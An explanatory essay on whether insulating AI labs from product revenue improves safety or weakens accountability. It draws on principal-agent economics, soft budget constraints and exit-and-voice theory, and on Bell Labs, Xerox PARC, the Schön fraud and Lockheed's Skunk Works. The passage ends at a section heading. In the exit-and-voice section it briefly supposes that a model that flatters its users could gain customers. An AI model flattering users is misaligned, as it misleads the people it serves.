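# Does insulating an AI lab from product revenue make it safer or less accountable?

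## What it means to insulate a lab from revenue, and why it could cut either way

The largest AI labs spend billions of dollars a year on chips, electricity and salaries. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to their models. Labs insulated from revenue have nothing to sell and rely on investors' capital or a parent company's profits. Supporters of this arrangement argue that it gives a lab time to be careful, since no customer is waiting for a release and no sales target is missed if staff spend another six months testing. Critics reply that people outside such a lab may never see what it does. It has no users to discover faults in its systems, and regulators and courts, which usually act on a product or an injury, have little to act on.

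The number of labs in this position has grown. McIntyre (2026), in *Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products*, relayed a Wall Street Journal account of a "new wave" of neolabs, research-first AI start-ups that raise large sums before they have a product or meaningful revenue. In May 2026, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and GeekWire columnist, counted twelve AI labs that sold nothing. Together they had raised more than $29 billion, at a combined valuation approaching $130 billion. The start-up Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built AI far more capable than people, explicitly argues for this arrangement, describing its work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Fortune (2025) noted that not much was known about the company beyond its stated aim.

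### Who pays, and what the payer can see

A lab is insulated from revenue when its funding does not depend on selling products in the near term. Insulation removes product pressure, which is the push to ship, grow and match rivals that comes from relying on sales. It may not remove schedule pressure, the push to meet a date, because a minister or a company chairman can set a deadline as easily as a customer can.

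Somebody still pays, and payers differ in what they can find out and what they can insist on.

| Payer | What the payer can see | What the payer can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | How the product behaves in their own use | Repairs, refunds or damages; they can also take their money to a rival |
| A parent company | Budgets, staff and results, if its managers ask | New priorities, a merger with another division, closure |
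| Investors | What the founders show them, plus whatever their contracts and board seats entitle them to | A plan for a return; they can refuse the next round of funding |
| A state | Whatever its inspectors and cleared officials can understand; the public may see none of it | Specifications, dates, access and secrecy |
| An endowment | What the trustees choose to look at | Little beyond the purposes in the founding documents |

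Every lab faces at least one of the five. When Safe Superintelligence launched, Hetzner (2024) observed that its founders had not made clear how they would cover costs and earn their investors a return. The same could be true of most neolabs. The twelve in Etzioni's count were valued at roughly $100 billion more than they had raised, and the investors who accepted those valuations presumably expect the labs to justify them eventually.

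Insulation of this kind also runs out. A lab that holds $3 billion and spends $1 billion a year has three years before it must persuade funders again, and its founders will probably start preparing a demonstration well before then. A parent-funded lab, whose owner or sister company covers its costs out of profits, has no such deadline. Its budget depends on how well the other business does and on the patience of a few executives.

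Someone who sees a danger may also not want to act on it. A parent company that learns of a hazard in its own lab has much the same reasons as the lab's managers to keep quiet. A customer harmed by the product has every reason to complain, but learns of the hazard only after it has done some damage.

### Four outcomes, and what would count as evidence

"Safer" and "less accountable" cover at least four separate outcomes, and one arrangement could improve the first while it damages the second.

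Safety culture is the habit among staff and managers of reporting dangers and acting on the reports. Mission statements are poor evidence of it because they are easy to write. It is much better to check whether work stopped after a particular warning and what happened to the person who raised it.

Outside scrutiny depends on outside checks, meaning people or bodies beyond management that can both learn of a danger and make the lab respond. A journalist who learns of a fault may have no power over the lab, and an agency with the power to close a site may have no right to enter it. Inspection records, lawsuits and published tests are all relevant to judging outside scrutiny, as is the time between insiders discovering a fault and outsiders hearing of it.

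A lab is racing if its managers bring a release forward or shorten testing after a rival's announcement, wherever its money comes from. Sales are only one motive. A lab with no customers can still race for prestige, out of national rivalry, or because its managers believe that the first lab to build superintelligence will shape everything afterwards. Researchers have built formal models of such races in which sales play no part.

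A lab can also be judged by the quality of its decisions, meaning whether managers choose sensible projects, notice their mistakes and change course. Cost overruns are evidence of poor decisions. Abandoned projects are harder to interpret, because stopping may have been the best decision. How long managers took to make the change that the first bad results warranted is better evidence, if it is judged by what they knew at the time rather than by how things turned out.

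### The multitask problem

Economists long found it odd that so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that employers do this because they cannot measure some parts of a job. They began with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well. The multitask problem is that rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the part that nobody can measure.

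In the version of their model most relevant to a lab, a worker can divide time among several tasks, and the burden of working depends only on the total number of hours. People are content to work up to some limit without a bonus. Beyond that limit, each further hour is more of a burden than the last.

Suppose a researcher divides the day between release work, which gets a product out of the door, and safety work. Let the personal cost be

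(total hours − 10)² / 2.

On flat pay, the researcher works 10 hours, the amount that is no burden. The researcher doesn't mind how those hours are split, so an employer who asks for five hours of each task will get them.

If the researcher now gets a bonus of 2 for every hour of release work and nothing for safety work, an extra hour of release work is worth doing as long as it adds less than 2 to the cost, which holds until the total reaches 12 hours. The researcher therefore works two more hours than before and drops safety work entirely, because only release work earns the bonus. This yields a bonus of 24 minus a cost of 2, or 22 in all. A conscientious researcher who kept five hours for safety would still work 12 hours but end up with 12 instead of 22.

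Whether that is a bad bargain depends on what the employer needs. Suppose the value of the day's work is release hours multiplied by safety hours, so that neither is any use without the other. Flat pay then yields 5 × 5 = 25, and the bonus yields 12 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result for a householder hiring a builder. If the job is worth nothing without its unmeasured part, the best contract that pays in proportion to measured results sets that proportion at zero, even if the builder does not mind risk.

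Bonuses cause this problem only because the employer can't observe both kinds of work. If it could, and paid 2 an hour for each, the researcher would again work 12 hours but would accept spending six on each kind, which would be worth 36. Better ways of measuring safety would therefore weaken the case for insulation.

The argument for insulating a lab applies this reasoning to the lab itself, with revenue from customers in place of the researcher's bonus. Customers pay for speed and features, which they can see, but not for a test that found nothing or an accident that never happened. A lab with steady money from elsewhere is like the researcher on flat pay, free to divide its effort however its leaders think is right.

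Parts of this fit AI development well. Safety is hard to measure, because a long period without incidents may reflect good work or good luck, and senior researchers and computing time are scarce enough that projects compete for them. Other parts fit badly. Most importantly, flat pay protects safety work in the example only because the employer asks for it. If the employer had asked for ten hours of making the model more capable, the researcher would have done that just as readily. Insulation likewise removes one reason to neglect safety without giving a lab's leaders a reason to pursue it, so the lab is only as careful as they choose to be.

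A lab without customers still has financial incentives. Its staff may hold shares that jump in value if the next investors like what they see, and investors can most easily see a demonstration or a high score on a public test. In the worked example, a bonus of only 0.1 an hour leads the researcher to work 10.1 hours and spend none of them on safety. Real people are unlikely to respond this strongly, because they often care about safety for its own sake, while the researcher in the example is assumed to be wholly indifferent between the two tasks. Still, a lab that gives up sales but keeps a strong financial reward for visible progress has removed less pressure than its founders may think.

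Much of the disagreement between labs that sell and labs that do not turns on another assumption, that release work and safety work compete. OpenAI and other companies with products have defended iterative deployment, releasing a series of increasingly capable systems so that faults show up while the stakes are lower. If they are right, selling makes safety work easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula covers this possibility. When one task can be measured and the other cannot, and the worker does some of both, the best bonus on the measured task is

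α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more of the measured and the unmeasured work is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The key term is C₁₂, which is positive if doing more of one task makes the other harder and negative if it makes the other easier. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1, the numerator is 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5 and 1.5 when C₁₂ is −0.5, while the denominator is the same in both cases. In this example, the best reward for release work is three times as large if releases help safety work as it is if they hinder it. No one has measured C₁₂ for an AI lab, and it may well change sign as systems grow more capable, since a fault that does little harm when discovered in a weak model could be ruinous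 in a strong one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to remedies that stop short of insulating a whole company. They find that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and reward results more strongly in the first. A company with products could follow that advice by giving a safety team fixed pay and its own budget. They also show that an employer who cannot pay for the unmeasured task can instead forbid some of the activities that compete with it. A rule against releasing any model before certain tests are complete would be one such prohibition. Neither remedy settles whose view prevails if the safety team wants to delay a launch and the sales team disagrees.

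### The soft budget constraint

The multitask model assumes that the employer knows which work is worth doing. Research funders often do not, and steady money has a weakness that appears only when a project is going badly.

Around 1980, the Hungarian economist János Kornai described the soft budget constraint, his term for the expectation that a funder will keep paying for a failing project. He saw it in socialist economies, where managers of state enterprises knew that the government would cover their losses, so they cared little whether they lost money. Many explanations were political, such as a government's fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* that a funder who cares only about money can also end up continuing to fund a failing project.

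A project might cost 1 now and 1 later, and return 1.5 at the end. It would lose 0.5 overall, so it should never start. But suppose the funder can't tell it from a good project at the outset and pays the first 1. When the funder learns that the project is bad, that money is already spent. Stopping would leave a loss of 1, while paying the second 1 would bring in 1.5 and cut the loss to 0.5. The funder therefore continues, which is the right choice at that point, and could not have credibly threatened to stop.

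The harm begins earlier, when people propose projects. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the head of a poor project knows it is poor but gains something private from finishing it, perhaps a reputation or a comfortable few years, and loses if the funder stops it early. Such people would not apply if they believed the funder would stop their projects, but a rich funder cannot make that threat believable, so it attracts them.

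The proposed remedy is to divide the money among several funders. If the first funder has only 1 to lend, the project's head must find a second funder, who cannot observe how closely the first one has supervised the work. The first funder must promise part of the proceeds to the second, so it has less to gain from supervising and supervises less. The finished project is then worth less, say 0.9 instead of 1.5, and no one will pay 1 to complete it. The head of a poor project foresees this and never applies, so weaker supervision ends up deterring poor projects.

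A funder's good intentions can soften the budget further. Dewatripont and Maskin consider a funder who also counts the benefits to the people running the project. If those benefits come to 0.3, the funder values the 0.9 project at 1.2 and makes the second payment. Governments and charitable foundations are the obvious examples, but an owner who is fond of a research division may do the same.

The same paper contains the best reply to its warning. Dewatripont and Maskin add a third kind of project, which also costs 1 in each of two periods but returns more than 2. Small funders who can't be relied on for the second payment discourage this project along with the bad ones, so capable people settle for something quicker and less valuable. The model has two possible equilibria, one with small funders and short projects and the other with large, patient funders and long projects. Nobody is worse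 off in the second than in the first, and some are better off. A lab that wants ten years of undisturbed funding is asking its backers to believe that it is the project that returns more than 2, when at the start they can't distinguish it from the one that returns 1.5.

The limited evidence on long-term funding that tolerates failure points both ways. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Howard Hughes tolerates early failure and gives its scientists great freedom, while the NIH had shorter review cycles and was less tolerant of failure. The Howard Hughes group produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. This suggests that insulation can improve the quality of decisions, at least where the funder has chosen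 people with strong records, but it has no bearing on safety.

Core, Guay and Verdi, in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* (2006), found that most excess endowments, meaning more money than a charity needs, lasted for years without leading to faster growth in charitable programmes. The charities that held them spent less on their charitable purpose and paid their chief executives more. Calabrese and Gupta, in *A Replication of “Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms”* (2019), also found no link between excess endowments and growth in programme spending. Unlike the first study, they found a link with growth in fixed assets such as buildings and equipment, which could be investment for the future. The evidence that surplus money leads charities to be badly run is therefore weaker than the first study suggested.

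AI labs that are all called "insulated" can fall under different cases of the model. A start-up that must win over new investors every couple of years resembles the project with two small funders, and its budget is fairly hard. A lab backed by one wealthy parent or one government resembles the project with a single large funder. Much of an AI lab's spending is also easier to recover than the model assumes, because chips bought for a failed experiment can be used for the next one. If the funder in the example could recover 0.6 of the first payment by stopping the project, it would do better to stop than to go on and gain 0.5.

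A more serious mismatch is that a poor project in Dewatripont and Maskin's model only loses money, whereas a dangerous AI project might make a great deal of money while putting outsiders at risk. A funder who is strict about losses would then keep funding it, just as a lenient one would. The soft budget constraint is a good reason to doubt that an insulated lab will spend well or admit its mistakes promptly, but by itself it is little help in predicting whether the lab will hurt anyone.

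### Exit and voice

Customers supply money, but they also react when things go wrong. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond to an organisation in decline. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). A company that depends on sales notices within months when customers leave. An insulated lab has no customers to lose, so any correction has to come from people who speak up or from staff and backers who leave.

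Having a voice in an organisation may not count for much without the option to leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* assumes that leaving and using one's voice both have downsides, and that leaders can prevent a departure by changing policy. Members with a voice in that policy get a share of what everyone gains when the departure is avoided. It seems to follow that people whose departure would not hurt the leaders have little bargaining power. In an AI lab, senior researchers have the most, because rivals would gladly hire them.

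Even researchers' resignations may fail as a warning. According to an essay in Washington Monthly, Hirschman thought that the managers of a "lazy monopoly" might welcome some departures, because they remove the people whose complaints are most uncomfortable. Private schools did this for bad public school districts by drawing away the parents who would have pressed hardest for reform. Any AI lab could have the same problem, since a project faces less internal opposition once the researchers most troubled by it resign.

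Critics of insulation can also expect too much of customers. Customers notice harm to themselves. A programmer will drop a coding assistant that breaks programs, but is unlikely to discover that the same model would help a stranger plan an attack, and might not switch to a rival even after learning of it. A model that flatters its users could even gain customers because of that fault. The threat of losing customers also does not restrain a company that runs a model on its own work without offering it to the public. A lab with a hundred million customers can do that as privately as a lab with none. Removing customers as a check therefore matters most for faults that ordinary use reveals, and much less for rare disasters that harm other people.

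### Why famous labs mislead

Theory doesn't settle the question, so the argument depends on historical examples, which are skewed. Jerker Denrell, who studies how managers learn from other firms, warned that companies with unsuccessful strategies close or change their approach, so information about what they tried becomes scarce (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). Anyone who studies the surviving companies therefore sees too few failures.

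Comparing only the labs that survive can mislead. If 100 cautious labs each produce results worth 5, while half of 100 reckless labs produce results worth 10 and the other half produce nothing and shut down, both groups average 5. But among the labs still open, the cautious ones average 5 and the reckless ones 10, so someone who looked only at those would wrongly conclude that recklessness works better.

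Admirers of insulated research usually cite Bell Labs, the American telephone company's laboratory, where researchers invented the transistor. Few people can name the corporate laboratories that spent freely for twenty years and produced nothing of note, so successes are overrepresented among the well-known cases. With hazardous technologies, failures tend to be overrepresented, because accidents lead to official inquiries and years of uneventful operation attract little attention. Comparing a celebrated research lab with a notorious accident would therefore reflect how cases become famous as much as how funding affects them. It is more reliable to follow one organisation through a change in its funding, or to compare two that handled a similar hazard but answered to different funders.

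Secrecy makes the problem worse. A failed product leaves unhappy customers, bad reviews and often a lawsuit, while a failed project inside a lab with nothing to sell may be known only to a few people bound by a nondisclosure agreement. Insulated labs therefore probably look better on record than they were, especially the ones outsiders could see least.

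## Bell Labs and Xerox PARC: research paid for by a dominant company's profits

Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones. AT&T's telephone companies bought their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on Bell Labs for the technology.

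Telephone customers paid for research at Bell Labs, so its funding did not depend on selling inventions. In Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, Michael Riordan recalled that a few pennies of every dollar people paid for toll calls supported research and development at Bell Labs and Western Electric. Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit* explained in 1976 that each local telephone company passed a small percentage of its revenue to AT&T, and that about half of that went to Bell Labs.

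In 1975 Bell Labs had an income of $656.5 million, close to the $710 million budget of the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic science. Most of Bell Labs' income paid for engineering. Western Electric supplied 49% for the design and development of particular equipment, while AT&T's 34% covered all the research. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) had earlier found that about 85% of the scientists and engineers were developing devices and systems for the telephone network or the military. The other 15%, about 500 people, did research and had the freedom Bell Labs is famous for.

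Much of the work those 500 did had no specific practical objective. Bruce Hannay, the vice-president for research, told Physics Today that "we're generous in our interpretation about what might be relevant". Staff studied psychology, economics and astrophysics as well as physics and chemistry, though managers excluded experimental high-energy physics. The transistor came from a research programme that began in 1946, which Nelson presented as an example of work that follows new science without a closely defined product in view. *Integrity in Industrial Research* (Brinkman, 2003), a defence of corporate science by a former head of research at Bell Labs, describes a small group that wrote the best program on the market for simulating semiconductor devices. One member said they had beaten much larger teams elsewhere because nobody needed anything from them the next morning.

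The needs of the telephone business still constrained the researchers, mostly through the people they met. William Keefauver, who ran the patent and legal department, said that the money didn't arrive "in sealed envelopes". Researchers knew the development engineers and talked over problems with them, he said, and both groups dealt with people at Western Electric and the telephone companies. Researchers had no tenure, and if someone's new line of research interested nobody else, managers eventually pressed that person to drop it or leave. Natelson (2018), a physicist who worked there from 1998 to 2000, recalled in the memoir *Looking back on the Schön affair* that a mentor called Bell Labs the best place in the world to work, except that the company could fire them all tomorrow.

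AT&T had nobody to race, and it introduced new technology slowly. Butler (2010), who co-wrote a history of Western Electric, replied to Riordan that the company often held back its own innovations, spacing them out so that each earned an adequate return. That pace might suit a developer of hazardous technology, but AT&T was protecting the value of equipment it had already installed, and it would presumably have delayed a safety improvement for the same reason.

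### What the 1956 decree forced open

In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, alleging that the two had monopolised telephone equipment. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, took AT&T's side. AT&T also ran the Sandia laboratory, which developed nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, told the Attorney General that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement enforced by a court, which let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked and stay out of every business except telecommunications. AT&T had suggested compulsory licensing two years earlier, and a congressional subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

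The government had power over an insulated laboratory because its owner was a large regulated company that a court could break up. That power weakened once another part of the government needed the laboratory's work.

The decree nevertheless released 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the United States. Watzinger and colleagues measured how much other inventors built on them by counting the later patents that cited them, since a patent has to cite any earlier one it builds on, even when the licence is free. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 others that had the same publication year, technology class and number of early citations. Later patents cited the two groups at almost the same rate until 1954. They began citing Bell's more often in 1955, when companies could already expect the settlement, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average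 Bell patent in the sample expired.

Over the first five years, citations by other companies rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in all. Most of the increase came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies. Citations did not increase in telecommunications equipment, because Bell's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones.

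Citations are a rough measure of innovation, and the comparison is valid only if Bell's patents would have followed the same path as the matched patents without the decree. The close match before 1955 makes that fairly plausible. The result suggests that AT&T's monopoly profits had paid for a good deal of knowledge that AT&T was poorly equipped to use. About 58% of the released patents had their main application outside telecommunications, where small companies could do more with them than AT&T could, but only after a court order.

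### Xerox PARC and the people who had to use its inventions

Xerox, which made most of its money from office copiers, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. The Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC* lists laser printing, graphical user interfaces, the Ethernet network and word processing among the technologies developed there. PARC researchers also built the Alto, an early personal computer. Xerox sold few of these successfully, but other companies profited greatly from the ideas. IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* traces the root concepts of Apple's Lisa computer and Hewlett-Packard's LaserJet printer to PARC.

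The laser printer is an exception to the usual account of PARC as a story of waste. Gary Starkweather built it from a modified copier and had a working networked system by 1971, according to Preimesberger's *Xerox PARC Research Center Looks Back on 40 Years of Invention*. It became a business worth billions of dollars and paid for every other project at PARC many times over, according to a passage quoted by ETHW, an engineering-history site.

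A simple example shows how both accounts can be right. Suppose a company spends 10 on each of ten projects, sells one for 300 and abandons the rest. It has tripled its money, and closing the laboratory would have been a mistake. But if one of the abandoned projects was worth 500 to somebody else, the company has also made an expensive error. The printer's profits justify Xerox's decision to fund PARC, but not its handling of the Alto. How much Xerox lost on the Alto is hard to estimate, because nobody knows whether a copier company could have sold personal computers well.

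Xerox could make use of the laser printer because it had people who understood printing and document management, but it had no similar business for the Alto, having left the computer industry in 1975. Bell Labs researchers worked beside engineers who had a network to run. Brinkman said a company needs both enough revenue and a wide range of business units able to use new technology before it can support broad research. PARC had the money but not the range of business units. Its problem was almost the reverse of the soft budget constraint, since Xerox paid for good projects and then failed to use them. The same could happen at Meta's FAIR, a more recent laboratory of this kind, if its researchers' best ideas suit some business other than social media.

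Bell Labs and Xerox PARC are weak tests of safety because a faulty telephone switch or office computer can be expensive but rarely hurts bystanders. But Bell Labs had a well-documented case of a different hazard, false results that managers had every opportunity to catch.

### The Schön fraud

Jan Hendrik Schön, a young German physicist, joined Bell Labs in 1998. AT&T had spun the laboratory off two years earlier as part of Lucent Technologies, which sold telecommunications equipment in a competitive market. Schön worked on transistors made from organic crystals, carbon-based materials that normally conduct electricity poorly. He soon reported that these crystals could act as lasers and superconductors, and that he had made transistors from single molecules. In *Plastic Fantastic*, a review of Eugenie Reich's book about Schön, Sarachik (2009) counted 45 papers by him in 2001, about one every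 eight days.

Schön had reused curves, whole or in part, to represent different materials and experiments, and had calculated others from equations. When investigators confronted him with a calculated curve, he told them, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better." One paper reported superconductivity in a plastic called polythiophene. Two of its curves, supposedly recorded under different conditions, matched at every point but one after investigators divided one of them by 3.96, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002). A widely circulated manuscript had data so regular that Schön would have needed some 5,000 measurements to obtain them.

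Schön's co-authors missed this partly because of how they divided the work. Christian Kloc grew the crystals and Zhenan Bao supplied molecules, while Schön alone made and measured nearly all the devices. He applied a crucial insulating layer on a machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany, which made it harder for anyone at Bell Labs to watch. Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author, asked for more data and details but never travelled to Konstanz to see the work. He was also preparing to leave for a post in Zurich.

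Bell Labs had a safeguard that most universities lacked. Someone else in the division was supposed to read each paper before it went to a journal. Natelson's papers went through this review. But when Schön claimed in a paper published in June 2000 to have seen the quantum Hall effect, a delicate phenomenon of electrons in strong magnetic fields, world experts on the subject who worked down the corridor first learned of the claim from the journal. John Rowell, a former Bell Labs director, told Physics Today that the old processes seemed to have been "forgotten or abandoned". Managers heard of problems in the autumn of 2001 and attributed them to sloppy record-keeping. When Natelson raised doubts that October with a Bell Labs theorist, the theorist was unconcerned, a reaction Natelson came to think of as the "But he's a genius" response.

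Bell Labs' funding also exempted it from a rule on research misconduct. American universities that accept federal research funds must have a procedure for handling misconduct, as Goodstein (2002) pointed out in *In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon*. Bell Labs took no such funds at the time, and it had no formal policy when the allegations against Schon arrived.

Outside physicists found the fraud by comparing graphs. According to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002), some Bell Labs researchers told Lydia Sohn of Princeton, a former postdoctoral researcher there, in the spring of 2002 that two of Schön's papers looked strangely alike. The papers described different materials, but their curves matched, even in the random electrical noise. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same noise in a third paper, and he and Sohn found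 more repeated curves, which brought the number of suspect papers to six.

Bell Labs responded by appointing a five-member committee under Malcolm Beasley, a Stanford physicist. One other member came from Bell Labs and another from Agere, a company that Lucent had spun off. The committee had no working devices to examine and no raw data, because Schön had deleted almost all of it, but it recovered numbers embedded in early drafts of the papers.

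*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) considered 24 allegations involving 25 papers and 20 co-authors.

| Finding | Allegations |
|---|---|
| Scientific misconduct by Schön | 16 |
| Troubling, but without compelling evidence of misconduct | 6 |
| No clear relationship to a publication | 2 |
| Total | 24 |

The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct. It found it harder to decide whether they had taken enough responsibility for checking the results, as it could find no accepted standard. It judged that they mostly had, but left questions open in one case, which Physics Today's account makes clear was Batlogg's. Bell Labs fired Schön and, as it had promised from the outset, published the report. It later required researchers to archive their computer records and to post manuscripts internally for comment.

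### Was insulation or commercial strain to blame?

There is a good case that commercial strain helped Schön fool Bell Labs. By 2002 Lucent's share price had fallen to about a fortieth of its peak at the end of 1999. Natelson remembered senior managers being preoccupied with earnings targets, and then with the plan to spin off Agere, just as Schön's output was becoming absurd. According to CERN Courier's *Plastic Fantastic* (2010), Reich also wrote that the need to justify keeping a strong basic-research department made Bell Labs' leaders easier to fool. Farrell Media reported that Lucent's chief executive promoted Schön's discoveries to investors. A laboratory funded by AT&T's monopoly profits would have had less need for a star researcher.

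Brinkman, vice-president of research until he retired in 2001, rejected this explanation. He argued that Schön did almost all the work in Germany while waiting for a visa, away from corporate pressure, and that nobody was asking basic researchers for products. He did accept a charge of neglect, because most managers were paying more attention to applied research. Brinkman had an obvious interest in defending the company, and his account of Schön's whereabouts doesn't fit well with that of Natelson, who was meeting Schön in the corridors at Bell Labs within months of arriving there in October 1998. But he was right that nobody needed Schön's transistors for anything. Engineers trying to build a product from them would probably have soon discovered that they didn't work.

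Schön's dishonesty probably owes little to either arrangement. *September 2002* (Garisto, 2022) relays Reich's finding that Schön was already smoothing data as a student in Konstanz. In 2002, the government-funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory fired another physicist, Victor Ninov, after an investigation into a claimed discovery of new elements. The laboratory had no share price to protect, but it did not publish its investigation report.

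Funding better explains why the fraud lasted. Researchers at Bell Labs had long worked independently, which succeeded because colleagues read each other's papers and asked hard questions. Commercial turmoil distracted the people who should have kept up that scrutiny, but researchers kept their independence. Pay and promotion also depended partly on scientific output, and papers are easy to count. Managers let Natelson know that he was far less productive than Schön. This is an example of the multitask problem, with papers as the measured work and careful checking as the unmeasured work.

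Publication eventually exposed the problem, though slowly. Journal referees had approved the papers. Other laboratories spent about two years trying to repeat the results, but their failures proved nothing because so much in this field depends on the skill of whoever prepares the sample. The matching noise, however, was visible to anyone who compared the published graphs, and Sohn and McEuen did not need Bell Labs's permission to do that. The insiders who first noticed the resemblance remained anonymous, according to *Engineering Ethics*, an account of the case for engineers. If the results had stayed inside Lucent, those insiders could have told only their own managers, some of whom had already accepted carelessness as the explanation.

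### Measured evidence on patience and research quality

When Azoulay and colleagues compared biologists with different funders, they had to account for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute picking scientists who were likely to succeed anyway. According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), they studied 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, following them until 2006. They compared these appointees with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to those who most resembled a typical Howard Hughes appointee. They also compared how much each group's work changed after the appointment date, so that a constant difference in talent would cancel out.

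By this method, a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Appointees also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment, and they moved into new subjects more often. We would expect this if secure scientists take bigger risks. It is hard to explain by Howard Hughes simply choosing better scientists, because they should have had fewer failures.

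The study cannot rule out that the Howard Hughes institute noticed promise that doesn't show up in publication records. Its grants also differ from the NIH's in money and prestige, not only in how patient the funder is, so some of the effect may come from those differences. Failure also did little harm in this setting, since a biologist whose paper goes uncited has lost some months of work. In a laboratory that handles something dangerous, the harm from 35% more failures could far outweigh the benefit of twice as many major successes.

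Pressure from shareholders seems to have the opposite effect on research. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. A company might withdraw after its research went badly, which would bias a direct comparison, so the study used movements in the NASDAQ index of technology shares just after each company filed. A falling market makes companies more likely to withdraw but should have little effect on the quality of their research years later.

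Suppose, using invented numbers, that of every 100 companies that file to go public, 90 go ahead when the market rises and 70 when it falls. If the companies that filed in a falling market later have patents that are 8% better on average, that gain must come from the 20 in every 100 that stayed private because of the fall. Their patents would have to be 40% better on average.

Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) summarised the study as finding that patent quality, measured by citations, fell by about 40% in the five years after companies went public, while companies that stayed private continued as before. An earlier draft of the study, Bernstein (2011), put the decline at 50% relative to the private companies. Skilled inventors left after their companies went public, and those who remained became less productive.

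The listed companies also hired new inventors and bought innovations from outside, so a decline in their own research may not have left them with worse technology. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) reported a separate study in which newly listed companies introduced more innovations than before, but the innovations were more conservative.

Bernstein's evidence is less relevant to insulated labs than it may seem. It concerns companies whose decision to list depended on the state of the market, and patent citations don't measure safety. More importantly, the companies that withdrew their plans to list still had customers, and many were presumably selling products just as hard as the companies that listed. The fall in patent quality is therefore evidence about the demands of public shareholders, which a lab could escape while still funding itself from sales.

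## Lockheed's Skunk Works: secret aircraft for a single customer

Profits from a parent company's other business funded Bell Labs and PARC. Lockheed, an American aircraft maker, protected one of its teams differently, by setting up a closed workshop in Burbank, California, in the 1940s to develop a jet fighter. The workshop became known as the Skunk Works, and under the engineer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson it secretly built spy planes for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the US Air Force.

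The team was isolated even from the rest of Lockheed. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992) reports that when Johnson gathered engineers for the U-2 spy plane in late 1954, he could not tell their supervisors why he was taking them. The government paid for the aircraft during development, so the Skunk Works did not need to find buyers in a market.

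Skunk Works still had to satisfy its only customer. In 1959 the CIA and the Air Force chose Lockheed over its rival Convair to build a successor to the U-2. Robarge (2012) explains in *Archangel* that the companies' records decided the choice. Lockheed had delivered the U-2 on time and under budget, while Convair's work on a supersonic bomber had run late and cost too much. Johnson's next contract therefore depended on his reputation with a small group of officials.

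### What the rules let the customer see

Several of the 14 rules Johnson wrote for running such a project limited who could be involved. Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules* lists one that restricts the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10% and 25% of the usual number, and another that strictly controls outsiders' access.

Other rules covered the team's obligations to its customer. It wrote as few reports as possible but recorded important work thoroughly. Every month it reviewed with the customer the money already spent and the projected cost of finishing. The two sides agreed on specifications before signing a contract, and Johnson recommended listing the important military requirements that the team would knowingly ignore, with its reasons. He also wanted the customer and contractor to work together daily to minimize correspondence.

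A buyer can use a monthly forecast to spot an overrun while there is still time to stop, and a list of ignored requirements to see which safety margins the designers have given up. Both are more useful than a thick progress report, but only if the buyer understands aircraft, because a buyer without engineers would have had to trust Johnson on nearly everything.

Johnson's rules called for subcontractors to do more of the basic inspection, with less duplication, and for the contractor to fly its own aircraft in the early stages. He argued that a company that never tested its designs would soon lose the ability to make good ones. Designers learned of their mistakes quickly this way, but the people who had promised the aircraft by a certain date were also the first to judge whether it was fit to fly.

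### The U-2, from contract to first crashes

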